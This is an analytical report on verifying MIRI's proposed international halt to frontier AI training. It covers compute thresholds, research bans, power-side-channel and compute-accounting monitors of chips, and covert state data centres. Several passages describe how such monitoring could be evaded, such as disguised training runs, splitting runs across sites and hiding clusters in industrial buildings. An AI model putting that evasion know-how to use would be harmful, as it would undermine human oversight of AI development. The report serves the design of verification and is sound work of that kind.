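The first row uses Rahman's assumption that methods would still improve by 50% a year under MIRI's agreement. The other rows show what happens if research continues as before. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, but at these rates a perfect register of large clusters would protect the world for two to six years.

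The figure of 10^26 FLOP is only an example, but a much higher one wouldn't change the results much. If a dangerous system took 100 times as much computation, each entry in the last column would grow only by the number of years in the middle column. Lowering the chip limit doesn't help much either. Cutting it from 16 to 8 would gain the inspectors less than eight months if the computation needed falls threefold each year, and less than five months if it falls sixfold.

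Scher and colleagues warn that if the computing power needed for dangerous AI kept falling for long enough, even ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. They don't know whether anybody could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

### Gains that may depend on large training runs

The table assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They took an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce the gain by adding and removing individual innovations in small models. Combined, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding estimates for untested innovations still left the total gain below 100 times.

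They then compared two language model designs at different sizes, the older LSTM and the transformer, which appeared in 2017 and is the basis of today's models. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. If the trend extends to the training runs of 2023, this one change made them several hundred times more efficient.

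Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two innovations account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. One is a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Both innovations help large training runs far more than small ones. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than chips improved.

If better methods help mainly in large runs, a cap on training would also slow the fall in computing needs, which would make a verifier's job easier. Researchers might miss some of the best ideas because they would look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulatory limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

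An extreme version of this idea appears in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until T also grows. Under this formula, a brilliant discovery would be useless to someone with too few chips.

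The evidence for such a strong effect is thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a modern model, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude. The earlier statistical analysis in *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that this kind of dependence on scale was negligible. Dependence on scale also doesn't explain why models kept improving during a year in which training runs hardly grew. Epoch AI attributes that improvement mainly to better training data, which may help small runs too.

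*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another possible reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers were planning large runs. Under a ban, anyone who continued in secret would have a strong reason to look for methods that work with few chips.

Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, what they call "small" is much smaller than what MIRI's rules call small. The large gains they report apply at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the Monitored Threshold, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in under ten days. Dependence on scale is therefore a reason to worry less about home computers, but little reason to worry less about runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

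### MIRI's ban on research

Scher and colleagues see three ways in which continued research could defeat their limits on training:

- Steady improvement, at the historical rate of about threefold a year. Governments would at least see the agreement weakening and could respond.
- A sudden jump. The draft credits the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving, worth nearly two years of ordinary progress, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. There might be little warning of another such discovery. The drafters expect that much better methods exist, because people learn from far less data than AI models do.
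- A different approach to AI altogether. An approach that didn't rely on today's large neural networks might need far fewer chips, and the training limits would then be irrelevant.

MIRI's draft would restrict the research itself. The restrictions would cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods designed to escape monitoring, and the development of better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. A division of the Coalition Technical Body would decide which restricted research may continue under supervision and which is banned. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned work.

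The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they have precedents for it. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The United States also treated cryptography as a military technology until 1996. In 1975, biologists agreed among themselves to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

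A ban could slow research a great deal even if it were hard to police, because most researchers want a legal job and a salary, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher (2026) informally guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the computing power needed would fall 1.2-fold a year instead of sixfold, and the drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take about 26 years instead of 2.6. Progress might slow less, because the people who carried on could be the most capable, and because a tenth of the researchers may have more than a tenth of the good ideas.

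### Counting the people who matter

Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre, so MIRI's plan for verifying the ban relies heavily on watching people. US and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do restricted work or now work in neighbouring fields. They would also track where these people work, and place permanent auditors in organisations whose legal work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Whether this is practical depends on how many people they have to watch.

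| Group | Estimate in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Probably hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is rough. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names on the papers and announcements for six models, then allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. The estimate of hundreds is weaker still, since it rests on common opinion in the industry and an interview with David Luan, then the head of an Amazon research lab. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model.

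Interviewing 5,000 people would be expensive but feasible. If each team did 200 interviews a year, interviewing everyone quarterly would take 100 teams. Covering all 70,000 conference attendees would take 1,400 teams, and nobody could interview everyone with basic technical knowledge. The system therefore depends on a small group with rare skills still driving progress. That is a reasonable assumption for large training runs, but less so for a new approach to AI, which might come from somebody outside the field.

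Interviews also depend on people telling the truth. Scher lists lie detectors as a possible tool but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Employment records are harder to fake for a whole group. If 40 specialists left their jobs in one year and nobody could say what they were doing, investigators could start with them. To reduce the temptation to join a secret project, governments could offer these people other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

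Larger teams are more likely to be exposed, as are larger networks of training sites. To take an invented figure, if each member had a 5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, a team of 50 would have about a 92% chance of exposure and a team of five about 23%. Scher and colleagues similarly expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large research effort, but accept that a few people with common hardware might escape attention.

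### Checking the code as well as the people

Inspectors could also look for the results of banned research in the training code that developers have to hand over. If they find a technique that isn't on the approved list, somebody has probably done banned research. A model that performs much better than its declared training should allow would raise the same suspicion.

These checks work well for companies that want to keep operating legally, but they don't catch a group that trains on undeclared chips, or one that develops a new method and saves it for when the agreement collapses.

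Scher's paper, one of six that MIRI's researchers presented at a workshop in July 2026, lists 28 possible measures. For known organisations, he suggests having an AI system read all their code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors don't see trade secrets. Several employees from different departments could also regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is going on, which would make it harder for managers to hide a project. For covert projects, his options include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, international search warrants, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for an illegal project.

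MIRI considers whistleblower protection the easiest place to start, because it needs no new technology. Other measures are further off. For AI code review, for example, inspectors would have to make sure that the AI saw all the code and couldn't be tricked. Short-notice inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which doesn't let members refuse them, but no member has ever requested one. Scher ranked the measures informally by cost and benefit and didn't test how much forbidden research they would catch.

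### What these checks would miss

The most serious objection is that researchers can develop new ideas with little computing power. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters of that size. An undeclared set of 16 H100s performs 10^21 FLOP in less than 18 hours, so in a year it could do the computation behind about 500 such innovations.

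The other half needed more computing power, and developers report that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. A secret group could therefore collect promising ideas but would struggle to find out which ones matter without a larger cluster, which would be easier to detect. How much this would slow the group down is disputed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes innovations ranging from those that save almost no training compute to the transformer, which reduces it 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

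A ban also can't withdraw research that is already public. The transformer, low-communication training and the recipes for many strong models have been published, and thousands of people know how to use them. A cheater could combine known methods in new ways or apply them more carefully. The ban would still stop researchers from openly sharing further improvements, and much of today's progress comes from researchers building on each other's papers.

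The line between legal and illegal work is unclear too. A better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one, and its inventor may not know this in advance. Training data is an even harder case. Epoch AI thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner and better-chosen data. Preparing data looks like ordinary office work, and a company could do much of it while building legal products. Scher lists a review of training data among his measures, but his paper deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. MIRI's draft gives that decision to the Technical Body. Researchers could ask it what is allowed, but the answers could change from year to year.

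### When AI systems do the research

All the headcounts are based on the assumption that people do the research, which has weakened since MIRI published its draft. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

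Both companies qualify these claims. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and people supervise the work that Claude leads. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. In an outside test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

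Even partial automation weakens a system based on tracking people. A covert project that needed 50 specialists might manage with ten and many AI agents, which have no employment records and wouldn't be a source of leaks to journalists. Anyone who has the model's files can copy the agents. Scher considers AI agents much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if smaller models that run on consumer hardware become good enough to do the work.

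Inspectors have some advantages. Watching an AI system closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching a person, so a treaty could require complete records of what the system does. Large numbers of capable agents also need a lot of chips, and if those chips are in declared data centres, inspectors can try to check what the agents are working on. Scher would go further and stop developers from building or spreading AI systems that can do AI research. This is still possible for future models, but not for models whose parameters are already public.

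Automation could also speed up the fall in computing needs. Economists describe this with a number r, where doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve AI research can set off accelerating progress. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI's analysis, limits on training computation make such a runaway process less likely, but there is still about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year once AI has taken over the research. A system that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need 10^21, which 16 H100s could perform in less than a day, so no limit on the size of clusters would work.

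### What a late start would cost

The Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP allows better models every year that governments wait, because training methods improve. By October 2026, eleven months after MIRI published its draft, a run at the threshold could achieve what would have taken about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods of November 2025 if efficiency had grown threefold a year, or about 5 × 10^24 if it had grown sixfold. The lower figure is already close to what DeepSeek-V3 used. After two years of sixfold growth, a run at the threshold would match one of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with the November 2025 methods, which is more than GPT-4's training used. Negotiators could lower the threshold to compensate, but inspectors would then have to find smaller groups of chips.

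Barnett's *The Closing Window*, another of the 2026 workshop papers, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrict AI. As MIRI summarises it, the main dangers are the spread of AI chips, better algorithms, and the release of models that can automate AI research. The last two are especially hard to reverse, because a government can't withdraw a published method or model the way it can buy back or destroy chips.

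Scher and colleagues add that large secret government data centres probably didn't exist when they wrote, but that states might build them if they came to see superintelligence as strategically valuable. If an agreement came only after that, hidden data centres could already be running, and AI systems could be capable enough that inspectors would have to control inference as well as training.

Delay would also allow a few more years to improve the tools for monitoring chips, which are immature. But governments can develop those tools while training and research are halted. Barnett recommends that they start now by tracking chips, funding verification technology, and setting up ways for the United States and China to share information. All three could begin before anyone agrees on a ban, though none would slow the fall in computing needs.

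## Registered chips used for forbidden work

MIRI's agreement lets declared data centres keep running existing models on chips that could also train new ones. Critics can therefore object that even if inspectors know where every large cluster is, its owner could use it for forbidden training while the inspectors watch the building.

Inspectors could detect forbidden work on registered chips by reading all the code and data on them, but neither companies nor armies would let a rival do that. Inspectors therefore need methods that show what kind of work a chip is doing and reveal little else. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed these methods for MIRI's Technical Governance Team in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and concluded that the task "appears difficult".

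### How small a forbidden run can be

Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, one H100 performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a 30-day month. Training a new model to the Strict Threshold therefore takes about 390 chips for a month, and further training of an existing model reaches its limit with 39. Both numbers are a tiny fraction of the chips in a large data centre.

| Registered H100s at a site | Share of a month's computation in a run of 10^24 FLOP | Share in a run of 10^23 FLOP |
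|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 0.39% |
| 100,000 | 0.39% | 0.039% |

Most research on chip-use verification aims to detect runs well above MIRI's legal limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s working for two months would perform about ten times as many operations as the Strict Threshold allows. A method that catches only runs of that size can't enforce MIRI's limits, but it could still catch a project on track to build superintelligence if such a project needs far more computation than the limits allow.

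### Switching chips off

The easiest claim to check is that a chip is switched off. A chip without power can't train a model, and inspectors can use seals, cameras and electricity meters to confirm that it has no power. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites this way, with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. But inspectors can't use this method to check what chips that stay on to serve customers are doing.

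### Limiting the data that chips exchange

Chips that train a model together exchange much more data than chips that run a model to answer questions. A word of text takes a few bytes, while one set of gradients for DeepSeek-V3 takes more than a terabyte at 16-bit precision.

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group could communicate freely, but each group's connection to the outside would carry only enough data for questions and answers. Inspectors would need physical access and slightly modified equipment, but they wouldn't have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods.

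Their example doesn't fit the limits MIRI proposed a year later, because a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in nine days and 10^24 in three months on its own. To get the same protection as at unregistered sites, inspectors would have to shrink the groups to about 16 chips. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3 at 8-bit precision, so many existing models would still run, but the largest might not. Each group could still exceed the limit on further training, just as an unregistered set of 16 could.

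Because of low-communication training, the cap would have to be far below what conventional training requires. MIRI's draft also lets the Coalition Technical Body restrict the chips' speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision, which would slow permitted work too.

### Measuring power

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, because chips that only answer questions never calculate or apply changes to the model's parameters.

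Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They used labelled recordings to build a classifier that distinguishes training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen. The clearest sign of training was the short, deep dip in power that the parameter update causes.

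*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor but recorded only permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether one meter on a building's electricity supply would be enough. When many chips train together, they all compute and then all pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls regularly.

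| Study | Sensor and data | Ordinary training detected | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip, 1,610 five-second recordings | At least 94% of recordings | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One chip, 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second periods | At least 99.9% of five-second periods |
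| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute periods | As few as 27% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

Disguising the training also slowed it by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In the simulated data centre, the only disguise that worked would require roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result.

As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators trying to deceive them. The new results are encouraging, but the researchers designed the disguises themselves, and a state's engineers could spend years on the problem. Two of the studies used a single chip. The third used no real measurements, and its method also raises alarms for other machines with a similar rhythm.

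A building's meter also can't enforce limits as low as MIRI's. In the simulation, the meter has to detect when one dominant training run replaces inference. Four smaller training runs, which together use 5% of the computing power, run in the background in both cases. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, each of those four would use about 1,250 chips and would cross the Strict Threshold in nine days.

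Sensors on individual chips could detect smaller runs, but they might produce too many false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. However, the estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single alarm, and inspectors could prioritize alarms that occurred on hundreds of chips at once.

Kimpson's method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work by mistake, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so they will notice the error. But if someone corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording as closely as the later monitoring.

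### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting comes closest to a full audit. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, it has three steps:

1. The operator keeps a record of everything the chips do.
2. The verifier picks some of the recorded jobs and reruns parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that the record is true.
3. The verifier adds up the confirmed work and checks that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

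The reruns need few chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours to account for each month. Suppose 0.039% of those hours went into a run of 10^23 FLOP, and the data centre's record describes them falsely. If a rerun always exposes a false entry, a random sample of 7,700 chip-hours has a 95% chance of catching at least one. Eleven chips could rerun that sample in a month, though a large model needs more than one chip at a time.

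Adding up the hours is harder because the verifier has to know how long the declared work should have taken, and chips don't always work at the same efficiency. If the estimate for the whole site is off by 1%, about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP remain unexplained in a month, enough for more than two forbidden training runs. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved research problems.

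Another difficulty is that a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Developers often let it choose words partly at random, which a verifier can reproduce if the operator records the random numbers. Rounding causes a subtler problem, because the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. A computer that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, rounding each time, but 1,001 if it adds the two 0.4s first. The order may vary with the hardware and with how many other questions the chip is answering. A tiny difference can change one word, and then every later word may change too.

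A rerun that gives different text therefore doesn't prove that the operator lied. Inspectors could require software that always adds numbers in the same order, though this may make the service slower. Or they could accept small numerical differences, but they would have to show that no false record could pass within that margin. Baker and colleagues outline options for controlling the problem but don't treat it as solved.

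Network records could make the accounts harder to falsify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a time-stamped hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The verifier could keep the hashes without reading the traffic and later ask the operator to show that the declared jobs match them. Nobody could then falsify the record of the traffic, but the verifier would still have to judge whether the declared jobs were legal.

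### Security features on the chip

A chip could record its own activity and sign the record with a secret key. This would give inspectors the most detailed view, and some security features of this kind are already common. But they are hard to protect from the chip's owner. Current designs aren't meant to withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory, and an inspected state may also distrust a chip that its rival designed.

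Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a separate secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips it communicates with. A protective case would destroy the chip if opened. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), however, predicts that the full system would be mainly in new chips, while older ones would run for years with limited guarantees or none.

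Chips that can only do inference would avoid much of the problem. Companies such as Groq already sell chips specialised for inference, and MIRI expects these to be inefficient for the long first stage of training. But MIRI warns that a determined government might be able to train models on them anyway, so the agreement would need chips deliberately designed to be incapable of training.

### Six layers of checks

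Baker and colleagues combine these methods with evidence from people. They propose six largely independent layers and argue that a complete version of any one could verify compliance alone.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | What each chip has computed | Hard to protect from states; may require new chips |
| Devices on the network between chips | Whether the data exchanged fit the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
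| Power and other physical sensors, combined with reruns | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for the total | Needs a separate data centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Violations found by spies, hacking or interception | Hard for third parties to check |

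The design comes from a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, and nobody has tested the layers together. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could defeat the three technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

In an agreement between rivals, the two layers of verification that are ready first are also easier for a government to undermine, because it can frighten its own employees into silence. It has less power over a sensor that belongs to the inspectors, but that technology is still at an early stage.

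### What is ready in 2026

Scher and colleagues estimate that chip security able to resist a capable state will take two to five years to develop. They took this range from a January 2024 CNAS report. They knew of no significant progress between that report and their own draft in November 2025, so they counted the two to five years from the draft's publication, which puts the technology between late 2027 and late 2030.

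Research on external sensors moved faster in 2026. Both single-chip experiments used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, which provides chips with measuring instruments for security research. Gargiulo and Kulp published their recordings so others could look for better disguises and detectors. They also cite a 2025 study of FlexHEG commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

The tested sensors each monitor one chip, but under an agreement an inspectorate would have to install and protect them on millions. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require inspectors on site continuously. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes with companies and for teams of attackers to test the equipment before anyone relies on it.

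### The cost of switching off

The draft requires operators to switch off chips that nobody can verify, which largely answers the objection that verification technology isn't ready. Immature methods would make the agreement more expensive, but inspectors wouldn't have to trust chips they can't check.

Leaving chips idle could be very expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3.1 billion. If they last four years, each idle month wastes about $65 million, not counting the value of the services they would have provided. MIRI's proposal acknowledges costs to industry and financial markets but doesn't estimate them. Many people and businesses rely on AI services every day and would notice a large shutdown within hours.

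Inspectors could limit the damage by choosing carefully which chips to switch off. The draft allows different rules for different sites and singles out data centres that companies used for frontier training as most in need of monitoring. If inspectors switched those off first, smaller groups of chips with restricted connections could keep some services running.

The greater risk is political, because governments under pressure to restore services might press inspectors to accept weak evidence. The United States and China could apparently each use their veto to stop the Technical Body from shutting down a data centre on their own territory. The other country would know that those chips were running without proper checks, but would have to respond outside the inspection system.

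### Training that consists largely of inference

All these methods depend on inspectors being able to tell training from inference. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model produces its attempts at problems by ordinary inference. A program then scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely.

A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a word fragment and six to learn from it. If the model learned from only one in four of its attempts, 57% of the operations would be inference. That ratio is only an illustration, and actual methods vary. Inference would often take an even larger share of the time, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text.

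The draft clearly counts reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors can apply that rule only if they know why a chip is producing text. The same model solving the same mathematics problem might be helping a student or generating material for its own further training.

The updates still leave evidence. Some chips must change the parameters, which is the step Gargiulo and Kulp found easiest to recognise. The operator must then send the new parameters to the chips that make the next attempts. An operator serving customers with an unchanged model doesn't need to do this. None of the three power studies included reinforcement learning, though Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 short periods of training that alternated with permitted inference.

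Because the ban would stop anyone from building large new models, the list of models that a data centre can legally run would change more slowly than under looser rules. This would help inspectors, who could use something like FlexHEG to compare the parameters in a chip's memory with registered versions. The list would still need regular updates, because the draft allows anyone to modify a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission.

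### Inference that advances AI research

Even a perfect test for training wouldn't show what a permitted model is being used for. MIRI's researchers considered this gap manageable because they assumed that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously capable of advancing superintelligence just by being run.

Inspectors can no longer assume, as the draft did, that running existing models contributes little to the research the agreement bans. Leading developers now report that their models do a substantial part of their AI research, though under human direction. Still, no one has shown that today's models could create superintelligence without further large training runs.

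In their July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues still aim to stop development before AI can automate AI research. Their conclusion that the plan is sufficient would hold for an agreement starting in October 2026 only with additional controls on inference.

AI companies already scan conversations for some dangerous uses, such as attempts to make biological weapons. The drafters don't know how complete this monitoring is or whether it would remain reliable for more capable models. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would leave people with 10,000 innocent conversations to review daily. Banned research would also be harder to recognise than a request for a weapon, because much of it looks like ordinary programming.

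Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's parameters inside a few well-guarded data centres and monitoring its use there. They also suggest training models to refuse work that violates international agreements. They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the models of 2024. MIRI is less hopeful about refusals, because no current defence stops a determined person who has a model's parameters from removing its tendency to refuse.

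Negotiators could also restore much of the original premise by allowing registered data centres to run only models from before a certain date. Customers would lose access to the newest systems, but inspectors would no longer have to judge the purpose of every conversation with a model capable of serious research. The rule would cover only registered chips, so anyone with a powerful model's files and 16 undeclared H100s could keep using the model if it fitted in the chips' memory.

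## Secret state programmes

Inspectors can measure a chip's power use or rerun its jobs only in buildings they know about. A government could sign the agreement and open its other data centres to them, but leave one off the register. Its own police would guard the site, and its officials would escort foreign inspectors around the country. One successful programme could defeat the ban, so critics don't have to show that most governments would cheat.

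A programme's chances of staying hidden depend on its size and when it begins. A government could convert a site that other countries already know about, build a new one in secret, or buy chips before signing the agreement and store them until it needs them.

### Converting, building and stockpiling

A secret project would be easier to hide in a factory that uses a lot of electricity than in a declared AI data centre, where inspectors already work. An aluminium smelter, for example, has power lines for hundreds of megawatts and an innocent reason to use them, so its electricity use might look the same after workers had replaced the smelting equipment with chips. But deliveries of raw material and shipments of metal would stop. A single visit would also expose the project, since anyone can recognise a large data centre from the inside. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors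 might visit every smelter. Visiting every military base would be much harder, because governments have long-standing reasons to keep foreigners out.

A new site leaves more traces. Workers have to lay foundations, install transformers and cooling equipment, and connect the building to the grid. They could bury the power lines, but that takes a long time and satellites can photograph the digging. Scher and colleagues therefore think that large data centres with buried lines probably don't exist today. Intelligence agencies have also found sites inside mountains. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's Fordow plant in September 2009, about two years before it began enriching uranium. Cases like this don't show how many other sites went unnoticed.

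Stored chips are hard to detect because they use no power and give off no heat. An ordinary warehouse could hold the 1,250 servers needed for 10,000 chips. Until a government switched its chips on, other countries would have to rely on sales records and informants to find them.

Those records can reveal a lot when buyers are careless. C4ADS found restricted chips in multimillion-dollar contracts that went through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The group also traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, enough for only about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. The Decoder describes a Bloomberg investigation that found plans to use more than 115,000 restricted chips in 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai. Neither case shows how well investigators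 would do against an intelligence service that kept its purchases out of such documents.

### Power and heat

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use 7 megawatts and 500,000 use 350 megawatts. Other server components, networking and cooling can roughly double these figures. The table shows the chips' power use and how long they would take to complete a training run at the Strict Threshold and one the size of Grok 4's, under the earlier assumptions about chip speed.

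| Hidden H100s | Power used by the chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 500,000 | 350 megawatts | 34 minutes | 12 days |

A site with 1,000 chips uses no more power than many office buildings, and it could break the rule in less than two weeks. But it would need 16 years to match a large 2025 training run, and many of its chips would wear out before then. A site with 500,000 chips could match that run in 12 days, so other governments would have to find it before construction finished. As before, the times for the largest sites are optimistic.

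Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove even if the chips are underground. If the operator did this by evaporating water, a 350-megawatt site would use more than 12 million litres a day, enough to fill about five Olympic swimming pools. A 7-megawatt site would use about 250,000 litres a day, as many factories do.

Generators would let a site avoid the grid, but they need fuel. Diesel generators producing 7 megawatts would burn roughly 45,000 litres a day, a little more than one tanker lorry carries. A 350-megawatt site would need about 65 lorryloads a day, or a gas pipeline.

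Scher and colleagues say that facilities with more than 10,000 chips usually stand out in satellite images because of their size, substations and heat. They point out that even public satellite images show the power lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants. This is good evidence for sites that use hundreds of megawatts, but weaker for a site with 10,000 chips, which needs a fiftieth as much power as one with 500,000 and could pass for an ordinary factory if its builders disguised the cooling equipment.

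National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a secret site. China uses about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 1,140 gigawatts, and a 350-megawatt site would add only 0.03%. Analysts have to look at individual users instead. If all of China's electricity went to users of 350 megawatts, there could be only about 3,300 of them, compared with up to 163,000 users of 7 megawatts. The real numbers are much smaller, but a larger site would be easier to search for because there are far fewer users of that size to check.

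A government could also split 500,000 chips among 50 sites of 10,000 and link them with low-communication training. The Grok-sized run would take about 25 days instead of 12, under Epoch AI's rule for the efficiency lost by splitting a run. No site would need a large power line, though the chips would still be missing from sales records.

### Which methods work at which size

MIRI's draft rates the search methods twice, once for a government searching its own territory and once for other countries checking on it. These are the main ratings for other countries:

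| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports by owners | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
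| Interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No | No | No |

Several of the methods in the table depend on an honest government, so the table is less reassuring about small sites than it looks. A government hiding a data centre won't report it, and inspectors can't visit a site until they learn its location from another source. For sites with fewer than 10,000 chips, the main remaining methods are foreign sales records and whistleblowers. The drafters themselves have doubts about finding 1,000 chips and are pessimistic about finding fewer than 100.

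The ratings for domestic searches differ most on human sources. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful to a country's own authorities for finding clusters of 100 chips or more, but whistleblowers as only somewhat useful. Foreign governments can't freely question another country's technicians, so they depend more on whistleblowers. All the ratings are Scher and colleagues' own judgements.

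*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and co-authors, sorts ten methods by how much help a verifier needs from the suspected country:

- National technical means need little or no access. They include satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.
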